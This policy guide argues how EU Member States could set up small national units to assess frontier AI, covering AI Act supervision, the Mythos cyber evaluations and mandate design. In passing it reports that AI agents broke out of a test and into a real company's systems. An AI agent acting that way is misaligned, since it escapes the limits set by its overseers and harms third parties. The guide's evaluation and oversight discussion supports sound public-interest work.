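# Setting up national technical units to assess frontier AI and advise government in EU Member States

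## What a national technical unit for frontier AI is

A national technical unit for frontier AI is a small public team of experts that follows the most capable AI models, assesses what they can do, and advises its government on what that means for the country. It does not enforce rules. Similar but larger bodies, which run their own tests on advanced models, are usually called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes (AISIs). The United Kingdom set up the first. Among EU Member States, France created a national institute in early 2025, Germany began building one in 2026, and the Netherlands is studying whether it needs one.

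In April 2026, any European minister might have asked what their country should do that month about Claude Mythos Preview, a model the American company Anthropic had just announced. It could find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's own makers in every major operating system and web browser. For that reason, according to *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), Anthropic held it back from general release and gave it to a group of organisations that maintain critical software. A national technical unit's job would be to judge how much more capable the model was than earlier ones and find out how exposed the country's own banks, hospitals and ministries were. The government would need both assessments to decide sensibly whether to start a patching campaign, ask for access, warn particular firms or do nothing.

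A national cybersecurity agency can handle part of this because it knows the country's networks and can tell their owners what to fix. But in April, hardly any such agency in Europe could say much about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight of them, and according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The BSI gained some insight into how the model worked but could not test it. The European Commission's AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice for AI models, but did not tell POLITICO whether they had discussed Mythos or whether the office had access to it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received a later version, Mythos 5, only in September, after months of wrangling over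 terms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that ENISA did not get the newest version.

The UK institute had tested Mythos Preview and published its results within a week. Any minister could read them for free, which is a fair argument against building a laboratory in every member state. But the results covered only the model, and the institute had not checked what they meant for Dutch hospitals or Czech banks. Relying on the UK institute also means depending on its access to models, which is not assured. Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

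### Frontier AI, capability evaluation, pre-deployment access

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that developers build on them. An agent is software in which a model plans a task, uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, checks the result and decides on the next step, with little human input. Which models count as frontier changes as developers release new ones. Mythos Preview was a frontier model in April 2026, and by September Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

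A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a good example. The testers first gave the model "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which it must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test single skills, so the institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

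The meaning of such numbers depends on the test set-up. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. The institute could not say whether the model could do the same to a well-defended network. The model failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control technology, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Much of a unit's job is to read results at this level of detail and tell ministers which parts they can rely on.

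Pre-deployment access is permission from a developer to test a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix what the testers find. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA, reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, testers at the UK institute found over a dozen weaknesses that users could have exploited to develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed by release. The institute has agreements for such testing with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

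### Who supervises what under the AI Act

A minister may reasonably ask why the supervisors under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cannot do the unit's job. The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is the underlying technology, such as GPT-5 or Mistral Large 3. An AI system is a product that somebody puts to use, such as software that ranks job applicants.

Only the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for models. The heaviest duties fall on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's legal category for the most capable models, who must evaluate their models and assess the risks (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Most AI systems fall to national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market. They can obtain documentation, data sets and source code, request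 corrections and impose penalties (European Commission, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*). In Germany, the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, took on this role on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Many states were slow to name their authorities. The deadline was August 2025, and in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of 27 countries (Marcelin, 2026).

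The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shifted some supervision of AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over an AI system when the same company or group of companies built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, as with a chatbot that a model developer sells under its own name. It also supervises AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities keep some cases, in particular where a sector has its own supervisor, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

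Nobody in this arrangement is responsible for telling a national government where frontier AI is heading. The AI Office and the market surveillance authorities check whether companies comply with the AI Act. The European AI Board, with one representative per Member State, coordinates how states apply it. A scientific panel of independent experts, chosen by the Commission, advises the AI Office and, on request, the market surveillance authorities.

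*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market, not by the exposure of any single Member State, while national security remains each state's own responsibility. A serious danger specific to one country's power grid could therefore fall outside the definition. A model can also be dangerous before it is on the market. Anthropic may have kept Mythos Preview out of the Act's scope by limiting it to a closed research preview, according to CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*. This is one commentator's reading and no court has tested it, but if it is right, the AI Office had no legal authority over the model the minister was asking about.

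### How state testing bodies arose

The UK founded its institute in 2023 as an outcome of the first major international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park. The institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore soon set up their own institutes. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes three functions for such bodies: evaluating AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies and scientists.

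When governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU announced an international network of institutes. In a Statement of Intent, they pledged to support the creation of such institutes and the links between them. The statement describes the institutes' work as research, testing and guidance on AI safety. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) reports that France cited the Seoul commitments when it launched its institute, INESIA, which brings together existing public bodies without creating a new legal entity.

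Germany had endorsed the statement too, but took more than two years to act on it. On 8 June 2026, two months after the Mythos announcement, its National Security Council decided to set up an institute. The announcement very likely influenced the decision. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, recalls a public debate about whether attackers might use Mythos to attack the country's financial system. According to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted experts who would quickly test new models "such as Claude Mythos" and advise the government on them. The institute began work in Berlin at the end of August, with staff of two existing agencies as its core.

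The names of these bodies have changed. The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its title, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more weight on national security and competitiveness. Germany kept both words. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* explains that security usually concerns attacks and misuse, while safety concerns unintended errors, such as a medical AI that overlooks a tumour. In practice the two overlap. For example, AI agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI have broken out of a test and into a real company's computers, which is both an error and an intrusion.

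### What the unit is not

The unit assesses what a model can do and what that means for the country. It has no power over anyone, though it is most often mistaken for a regulator, which checks whether a product complies with the law and can punish the company if it does not. The German government has given its institute an expressly non-regulatory mandate. The main argument for this is that developers will more readily show unreleased models to a scientific partner they trust than to an authority that might use the findings against them. The drawback, as Wählisch describes it, is that an institute without powers can find a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the company delay a release or strengthen its safeguards, and it may lose its access if it criticises too loudly. A unit therefore needs a regulator to which it can pass serious findings. The two roles can also be combined,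 as in the EU AI Office, which houses both technical safety staff and enforcement.

Many governments already have an AI advisory council of professors and executives who meet a few times a year. For example, the steering committee of Germany's expert platform on AI held its 17th meeting on 22 June 2026, with the research minister present, and discussed the AI roadmap in the government's technology strategy (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026). Such councils are useful for advice on long-term direction, but their members have other jobs and cannot spend three weeks testing a model as soon as it is released. If a minister asks about a new model two days after its release, the council can offer an opinion, probably a good one, but no test results.

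An academic AI centre, such as the large German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), has people who can measure AI systems, but they spend years on questions that advance the field and publish what they find. A unit answers the government's questions, often within days, and must keep some of its answers confidential. There is also a legal limit. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that only government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information may carry out certain evaluations that touch on national security. A unit can still commission work at a university or borrow its staff.

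A ministry is most likely to confuse a national technical unit with the team that helps civil servants use AI, and may be tempted to give that team the frontier work because its technical staff already work in government. The Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 30-1* (2026) reprints a March 2026 speech in which Germany's digital minister spoke about one tool of this kind, the federal administration's Kipitz. The skills needed to provide such tools and to assess frontier AI overlap less than one would think, because choosing a reliable assistant for drafting letters teaches little about whether a model can take over a network. A team whose success depends on wider use of a supplier's model also has less incentive to tell the minister what is wrong with it.

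### What the unit studies and what it delivers

The unit has three objects of study: the progress of frontier AI, its impacts on the country, and the policy implications.

Progress means what models can do now and how fast that is changing. For example, a unit might publish a regularly updated estimate of how quickly models are gaining cyber skills. The UK institute tracks this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a fixed success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the time horizon by just under three and the second by nearly six.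 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though the institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A minister who had planned around the November figure would have had to revise those plans twice by the summer.

Impacts are what those capabilities do to a particular country's security, economy and public services. The typical output is a situational assessment, a regular report to government on the state of frontier AI and what it means nationally. *AI Security Institute* (2026), by the German industry association Bitkom, proposes such reports as a core task for the new institute. After Mythos Preview, an edition for the finance and interior ministries might have included an estimate of how many of the country's smaller banks, hospitals and town halls run networks like the weakly defended one in the British simulation.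 No foreign institute will make that estimate, and the unit could not make it without the cybersecurity agency's knowledge of which organisations run which networks.

Policy implications are the choices that follow for the government. Some involve familiar measures. The AI Security Institute ended its evaluation by urging organisations to install security updates regularly, control access and keep comprehensive logs, which was sound advice before Mythos and became more pressing after it. Governments also face new choices. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, which in effect disabled them for every customer until the US government relented. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that Europe should depend less on American frontier models. A unit could write its government a short options paper on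 what to do if the same thing happened to a model that the country's cyber defenders rely on. The paper would compare the cost and timing of using a second supplier, running a weaker model on the state's own machines, and making a joint arrangement with neighbouring countries.

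## Deciding whether to set up a unit and writing its mandate

The case for a national unit rests on three premises, all broadly right. National security is each Member State's own responsibility. EU supervision of AI models addresses risks to the Union market, so a danger to one country may go unexamined. A government without its own experts cannot tell good outside advice from bad. These premises justify hiring a few people who can read test results and work out what they mean for the country, but they are not enough to justify a national laboratory.

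*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute RAND Europe and the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), concludes that most European governments follow frontier AI poorly and that this matters for ordinary decisions. Labour policy, for example, depends on which sectors AI will automate first, and military planning depends on whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

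Negele and colleagues' formal recommendation, however, is for the President of the European Commission to commission a report, ideally within six months, on how Europe should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work). On Member States, they only ask whether more should set up institutes and which mandates would avoid duplication. A minister can cite their work as evidence of the gap, but not as a recommendation to fill it with national units.

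### National security and duplication

The AI Office has no mandate to work on national security, whereas the British and American institutes do. If a defence minister wants to know whether a new model could help an enemy attack the army's supply systems, nobody in Brussels has the job of answering. The office also has little capacity to advise on civilian questions. In late 2025, Negele and colleagues judged its team too small to keep the EU's own institutions informed about frontier AI, let alone 27 governments.

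A finance ministry will object that the country already helps to pay for the AI Office and should not pay for a second one. This is a fair objection to duplicate testing, since three governments that run the same cyber evaluation on the same model pay three times for roughly one result. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* asks for at least €75 million a year for a German institute once it is running. If every Member State spent that much, the total would be about €2 billion a year, whereas the AI Office started with €46 million.

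The finance ministry's objection is weaker for the rest of the unit's work, because the AI Office's staff do not study one country's hospitals or brief its cabinet. A sensible response is to write into the mandate that the unit uses other bodies' test results wherever it can and repeats a test only when it has grounds to doubt the result.

### One country's exposure

The AI Act's Union-wide definition of systemic risk is a weaker reason for national capacity than it sounds, though Pralle and colleagues count it as one. The definition determines which models the AI Office supervises, and it covers foreseeable harm to public health and public security. A model that could disable Dutch storm barriers could very likely disable infrastructure elsewhere too, so the AI Office would probably supervise it already. The real gap is in knowledge of what each country depends on. The Netherlands relies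 on pumps and barriers and Estonia on digital public services, so the same model may threaten one far more than the other. Somebody has to combine the test results with a map of the country's dependencies. A few people in the cybersecurity agency could do this if they understand the models well enough.

### Judging outside advice

Governments that lack experts often commission advice instead. The main argument against relying on this, made in CFG's *AI Preparedness*, is that without enough knowledge inside government, officials struggle to ask the right questions or judge conflicting answers. Suppose that after the Mythos announcement one consultant had told a health minister that any hospital could now be taken over, and another had said that the British test proved nothing about real networks. Both would have been exaggerating, but to recognise this the minister would have needed someone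 who knew the limits of the British test and the state of the country's hospital networks.

The best objection to setting up a unit is that the country may already have people who can do its work. The Netherlands, for example, has advisers who have already published a judgement on frontier AI. In December 2024 the intelligence services AIVD and MIVD and the counterterrorism coordinator NCTV concluded that AI capable of gaining control over people by itself was not a national security threat for the time being, and rated the chance that it would affect national security as very small. Nicolaï (2026), a member of the Dutch Senate, asked the government in September whether it had revised this judgement after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the company Hugging Face. In October the head of the AIVD, Simone Smit, said that AI might be a threat in its own right, according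 to Metro's *AIVD-baas waarschuwt voor AI als eigenstandige dreiging* (2026).

So existing advisers do change their minds, and the AIVD is investigating the question. But nearly two years passed between the two public judgements, and the second was a remark in a podcast. The services may have told ministers more in private. In 2025, Negele and colleagues found that Germany had AI specialists in the Chancellery, five ministries and the BSI, but no one whose job was to tell the government as a whole where frontier AI was heading.

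A government can test its own advisers by asking each body what it sent to ministers in the two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and whether anyone there could explain the limits of the British evaluation. If one body did well, a formal task and a few more posts there may be all the country needs. If none did, the government should start hiring before the next such model appears, because CFG estimates that security clearances alone can take 6 to 18 months.

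### Scarce experts and closed models

Two further objections concern whether a unit could do the job. Europe has few people who can design a good evaluation of a frontier model, and 27 governments would be competing for them. Negele and colleagues think a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of talent, but they also report that the AI Office struggles to recruit technical staff fast enough, and that many of the best-qualified Germans work in Silicon Valley or for foreign institutes. Recruiting would surely be even harder for 27 national laboratories.

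A unit that mainly interprets results needs people who are easier to find, probably good security researchers or machine-learning engineers who can also write for ministers. Some of them would take a job in their own capital but not in Brussels. The shortage of staff is therefore a strong argument against a laboratory in every state, but only a weak one against a small unit.

Access to models is the other worry. Pralle and colleagues concede that even Germany may struggle to get access to models before release, given recent reports about the UK institute's difficulties. A smaller country should expect more difficulty, because every extra tester takes up a developer's time and adds a risk of leaks. But much of the work needs no special access. A unit can test released models, study open-weight models (whose files anyone can download and run), read other institutes' evaluations and investigate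 the country's own weak points. Access to released models can also lapse, as the US export-control directive of June 2026 showed, so a unit needs more than one source. A government that sees no use for a unit without early access should not set one up.

### Cheaper alternatives

The simplest alternative is a commissioned study, such as *Mission AI* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021), written for the Dutch government's Scientific Council for Government Policy. CFG cites it as a warning because it took three and a half years, ran to 500 pages and did not mention large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The criticism is a little unfair, since the government had asked about AI and public values, and the study appeared a year before ChatGPT. Still, OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, while the work was under way. A study is enough when the question will be the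 same in two years, such as how to divide liability between a developer and a hospital, and when some official can judge the answer. It is too slow for deciding how to respond to a newly released model.

A state can also second experts to the AI Office. This is probably the best value for a country that mainly wants to influence how the AI Act works in practice and to have contacts in Brussels. The AI Office gains staff it finds hard to recruit, and the experts return with experience few national officials have. During the secondment, however, they work for the Commission, so they cannot pass a developer's confidential information to their own ministry and will not work on national security. Secondments are enough only if someone at home can use what the AI Office publishes.

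A unit shared by several states deals best with the shortage of experts. One team could test a model for all its members, and a developer would have to negotiate with one partner instead of several. A shared unit is enough for measuring what models can do, but it is less suited to studying a member's secret weaknesses, because few governments will tell their neighbours which power stations are easiest to attack. Each member will also want its own questions answered first when a model is released.

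Most small states would do best to combine two or three people at home, who know the country and advise its ministers, with a share in a joint testing team. A large state with its own intelligence services and a lot of critical infrastructure has a good case for a full unit. Whether it also needs its own laboratory depends mostly on how much it trusts foreign institutes to keep sharing their results. Pralle and colleagues point out that Germany still depends on those institutes' willingness to share.

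### The Dutch exploration

In July 2026, the Dutch cabinet promised in *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* to explore the "desirability and feasibility" of a Dutch AI safety institute, taking account of the bodies that already advise it on AI. It also said it would seek to join the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the renamed network of institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit. The cabinet promised to keep monitoring technological developments, but did not say which body would do this.

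Political support grew in September. During the annual budget debate, Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, proposed an AI safety institute, possibly with countries such as Germany and France. The Christian Democrat leader, Henri Bontenbal, backed the idea (Nieuws.nl, *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI*). A day later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he wanted one too, preferably set up with France, the United Kingdom and Germany (Nieuws.nl, *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland*, 2026).

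The Dutch cabinet has not yet decided whether to set up the institute. It adopted a national vision on AI on 6 November, and Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026) still describes the institute as a possibility under investigation. In the same announcement, the cabinet promises a plan for computing infrastructure in early 2027 but gives no date for the institute. Looking at existing bodies first is sensible, but an exploration with no deadline can easily go on for years. The cabinet could avoid this by naming the official who must report, the date the report is due, and the findings that would lead it to decide against the institute.

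### Writing the mandate clause by clause

A mandate should begin with the unit's tasks. Bitkom proposes four for Germany: testing frontier models under controlled conditions, writing regular situational assessments, researching safeguards, and working with other institutes on evaluations and standards. Other agencies would remain responsible for responding to attacks in progress. Bitkom wants the research to be internationally competitive because it believes good publications attract staff and persuade developers to share unreleased models. A unit of ten people cannot do all this, so its duties should be to write the situational assessments and answer urgent questions quickly. It should run its own evaluations when nobody else has run the test the government needs, and do research only where the other tasks require it.

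The next clause lists the risk areas. Bitkom names four: offensive cyber capabilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI systems, and mass manipulation. The German proposals that Pralle and colleagues summarise cover the first three. Manipulation is hard to include because its effects are difficult to measure, and a government body that studies what sways voters will attract suspicion however careful it is. A small unit could reasonably leave it to universities at first. The clause should also settle whether the unit covers the effects of AI on jobs. These effects matter to any finance minister, but a mandate limited to national security excludes them unless the text adds them.

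The mandate must then define which models the unit follows. The legal category of general-purpose models with systemic risk is convenient because the AI Office already applies it, but it is too narrow. Pralle and colleagues give the example of genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also want a definition that covers both open and proprietary models and does not depend on today's model designs. But if the definition is very wide, the unit will spend its time on every new medical or image model that a ministry finds interesting. The mandate could reserve "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose models and agents, and let the head of the unit add specialised models that could cause comparable harm, with a written reason for each.

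Bitkom would send the assessments to the digital, interior and defence ministries, the Chancellery, the National Security Council and other ministries concerned. Having this many recipients is fine provided that one of them has to respond, because otherwise each ministry can assume that another is acting on a warning.

The mandate should give the unit an explicit right to publish. Without it, a minister can hold back an inconvenient finding about a model the government has just bought, and outside experts cannot check the unit's work. Bitkom wants researchers at its proposed institute to publish at leading conferences, but its proposal does not include this right. The mandate can reasonably exempt classified material, developers' confidential information, and details that would help attackers. The head of the unit should decide what falls under these exceptions. If a minister may delay publication,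 the mandate should limit the delay to perhaps a month.

Finally, the mandate should list what the unit will not do. Bitkom would exclude labour, consumer and data protection and AI ethics, because other bodies deal with them. It would also leave AI competitiveness and data centre expansion to other parts of government, which could still ask the institute for technical advice. Bitkom calls this mission discipline and sees it as a defence against political capture.

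### Narrow or broad scope

Germany seems to be moving toward a broader mandate. According to Pralle and colleagues, the National Security Council's decision in June 2026 dealt mainly with cybersecurity. By the end of August, the digital ministry had announced a second phase in which the institute will study the opportunities of advanced AI as well as its risks, strengthen the country's resilience, and pass security findings to business and civil society. The announcement did not fully define the limits of this role.

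There are good arguments for a broad mandate. Ministers will ask about growth and jobs anyway, and a unit that can answer will have more support when the budget is tight. Some opportunities are also inseparable from the risks, since the same skill that lets a model break into a network can help defenders find the flaw first. And companies can act on warnings only if those warnings are shared outside the ministries.

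The arguments for a narrow start are stronger, at least for a new body. Pralle and colleagues warn that an unsettled scope leaves developers guessing whether the unit will later become a regulator. A unit that also has to promote AI will find it awkward to report that a promising product is dangerous. Bitkom represents more than 2,300 digital companies, which have an obvious interest in an institute that stays away from consumer protection and regulation. Its arguments should therefore be checked, but the point about a small team's attention holds regardless. The government can start with security, set a date for reviewing the scope, and say from the outset which subjects it will never add.

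### Authority or advice

CFG wants governments to concentrate AI expertise in "units with genuine authority rather than advisory mandates", while Bitkom, like Pralle and colleagues, wants a scientific body without regulatory powers. CFG does not define authority, but it seems to want influence over decisions inside government, which the German proposals do not rule out. One of its main examples is the UK institute, which has no power over companies. Its other British example is a chief technology officer from industry who became the prime minister's AI adviser.

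Power over companies would let a unit demand access to a model and delay its release, but it would also make developers more reluctant to share anything voluntarily and would overlap with the powers of the EU AI Office. A national unit has little to gain from it. Influence inside government has much smaller drawbacks. The unit's head can have the right to brief the prime minister directly, and the responsible minister can be required to reply to each assessment in writing. CFG is right that advice is easy to ignore without measures like these.

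It is harder to decide what should happen when the unit finds something dangerous in a particular model. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the German institute might share only general findings with the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, and no confidential information that either could use against a developer. This would reassure developers, but taken literally, it would stop the unit from warning a regulator about a specific model that is about to cause harm. If developers knew about a narrow exception for serious and imminent danger before they shared anything, it would probably reduce their trust only slightly.

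### A model mandate and the signs of a bad one

The following text is only an illustration, written for a small unit in a mid-sized Member State:

> The unit assesses frontier AI and advises the government on what it means for the country. It covers the most capable general-purpose models and agents, open or proprietary, and specialised models, including biological ones, that could cause comparable harm. It studies cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, and effects on essential services. It sends the cabinet a situational assessment every three months and answers urgent questions within five working days. The responsible minister replies in writing within 30 days. The unit publishes its findings, except classified material, developers' confidential information and details useful to attackers. It has no regulatory powers and gives regulators developer-specific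 information only to avert serious, imminent harm. It does not promote AI. The government reviews this mandate after two years.

A bad mandate is often recognisable from its text. It uses verbs such as "support", "promote" and "coordinate", which do not define when a task is finished, and it gives staff no grounds for refusing a request. It may also list pre-deployment access as a task. Only developers can grant that access, so the unit fails to fulfil its mandate as soon as one of them declines.

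Other faults in the mandate appear in the first year. If staff spend most of their time choosing chatbots for ministries or writing speeches about innovation, the exclusions are too weak. If developers' lawyers ask at every meeting who else will see the results, the clause on regulators is unclear. If three ministries each ask for a separate paper on a new model in the news, and none of them has replied to the unit's last assessment, the mandate does not specify whom the unit advises.

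## Choosing the host institution and legal form

The host institution hires and pays the unit's staff, arranges their security clearances and signs agreements with developers. Its legal form, such as a ministry department, a public agency or a state-owned company, determines how freely it can do these things. The choice is evidently hard. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an institute but still had no concrete plans for its long-term organisation by late October, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

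### What a host should offer

The host should have no power to punish developers, because they decide whether the unit sees their unreleased models. It should also be close to ministers, because a warning about a new model loses most of its value if it takes three weeks to pass through an agency's hierarchy. Some of the unit's material will be secret, such as an intelligence report on who is misusing a model or a list of hospitals with weak networks, so the host needs cleared staff, secure rooms and secure computers.

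Freedom over pay and budget matters because ordinary public-sector rules cap salaries and often require unspent money to be returned at the end of the year, while developers can release models at any time. Speed means how soon the host can put people to work. Technical colleagues at the host help because a team of ten cannot include a specialist in every field and may need to consult, for example, a malware analyst.

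The host should help protect the unit from political redirection. Wählisch recommends stable funding, public research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, and cites the American institute, which a new administration renamed and redirected in 2025.

Some of these criteria conflict. Ministers read the papers of a team that works close to them, but they can also easily put pressure on it. Basing the team at a university makes such pressure harder, but ministers are then more likely to overlook its work.

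### Seven possible hosts

The table rates seven kinds of host from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) for a typical Member State. The ratings are rough judgements, informed by the French, German and British cases below, and any government should replace them with its own.

| Host | No powers over developers | Close to ministers | Classified material | Pay and budget | Speed | Technical colleagues | Protection from redirection |
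|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of government or security secretariat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Digital ministry | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity agency | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Market surveillance authority | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Public research or metrology institute | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| State-owned company | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 (with a statute) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
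| Network of existing bodies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A prime minister's office or national security secretariat offers the most direct access to decision-makers and already handles classified information. It usually has few technical staff and few posts to spare, so it suits two or three advisers better than a laboratory. The unit's standing depends heavily on one politician's interest, and the unit may lose it at the next election.

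A digital ministry has somewhat more technical staff and can host a larger team. But it usually also promotes the country's AI industry and often leads on applying the AI Act. A unit inside it may have to tell its own minister that a product the ministry has praised is unsafe. The ministry scores 1 on pay because a team inside a ministry can get special salaries, as the British institute has.

The cybersecurity agency is the natural candidate in most small states. It has clearances and security researchers, and it can answer quickly. When several publications reported AI advances on mathematical problems, the French agency ANSSI issued a notice within days on what the advances meant for cryptography. Governments need this kind of answer, and a new body would have struggled to give it. But such an agency tends to see AI as a cybersecurity problem, so its unit may neglect biological weapons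 or loss of control until somebody outside asks about them. If a unit's first four situational assessments are all about software flaws, it is probably neglecting other risks.

Many cybersecurity agencies are also gaining powers. France has yet to pass its law implementing NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. According to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, the bill would place about 15,000 organisations under security duties that ANSSI would check, and the most critical could be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover. Members of parliament added software publishers in committee, so the bill could also cover companies that develop AI tools. A government should therefore consider the powers the agency is about to get as well as those it has now.

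A market surveillance authority can lend staff quickly and knows the AI Act, but developers have more reason to distrust it than any other host. A research or metrology (measurement science) institute is slower to lend staff and knows the AI Act less well, but developers have less reason to distrust it. Some also have evaluation experience that few ministries could match. The French national laboratory LNE, for example, had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems when it joined the French institute (LNE, 2025). But laboratories of this kind are used to planned projects and open publication, so a minister who needs a confidential answer within days may find them slow.

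A state-owned company can offer the best pay, but only with suitable legislation, and it takes the longest to set up because it starts with no staff, premises or clearances. A network of existing bodies can start almost at once with people who already know the subject, but it has no staff or money of its own, and each member may assume that another is doing the work.

### France: a network steered from the centre

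France has tried the network model on the largest scale. On 31 January 2025 it inaugurated INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, which groups four existing bodies: LNE, ANSSI, Inria (the national research institute for digital science) and PEReN (a state centre of expertise in digital regulation). INESIA has no separate legal existence, so the four members remain the employers and it has no payroll of its own to compare with the British institute's.

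The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), part of the prime minister's office, leads INESIA jointly with the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), according to InDiplomacy, which carries the French foreign ministry's account of the launch. The SGDSN is unusually well suited to this role. It prepares the president's defence councils, and Clubic reports that Emmanuel Macron devoted an entire council to AI in October 2026. It also has more technical staff than most central offices because it includes ANSSI. An SGDSN organisation chart lists 666 staff at ANSSI at the end of 2023 and another 43 at Viginum, the service that detects foreign digital interference. Few other member states have a comparable body at the centre of government.

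INESIA started quickly but took about a year to publish a programme of work. Its members were active in 2025, as LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* notes, but had not set out their priorities. The roadmap for 2026 and 2027 contains eleven projects under three themes and a cross-cutting strand.

The theme of supporting regulation has four projects. INESIA's members will provide evaluation tools to the national regulators that enforce the AI Act, of which France has at least 16, and the DGE will hold quarterly meetings to update members on how the Act is being applied. ANSSI and PEReN, with help from Viginum, will build an open-source reference library for testing detectors of AI-generated text, images, sound and video. ANSSI also leads SEPIA, a project on the security of AI products. SEPIA's participants first catalogue known attacks and defences, then develop tests that outside auditors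 can carry out.

Another theme, on systemic risks, is closer to the work of a national technical unit. Its three projects cover the risks of the most capable models, the evaluation of AI agents, and France's place in the international network of institutes. According to LeMagIT, the reason for the project on model risks is that outsiders generally have to rely on developers' own reports about their models for the most serious dangers, such as offensive hacking and biological weapons. INESIA's members want to identify the most relevant research, assess ways of reducing the risks, and build test data.

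The programme is sensible, but it is closer to a research and standards plan than an advisory service. INESIA's job also includes regulatory projects for the enforcers of the AI Act, work that Germany says its institute will not do. A developer that shares an unreleased model with INESIA would want to know which INESIA members will see the results.

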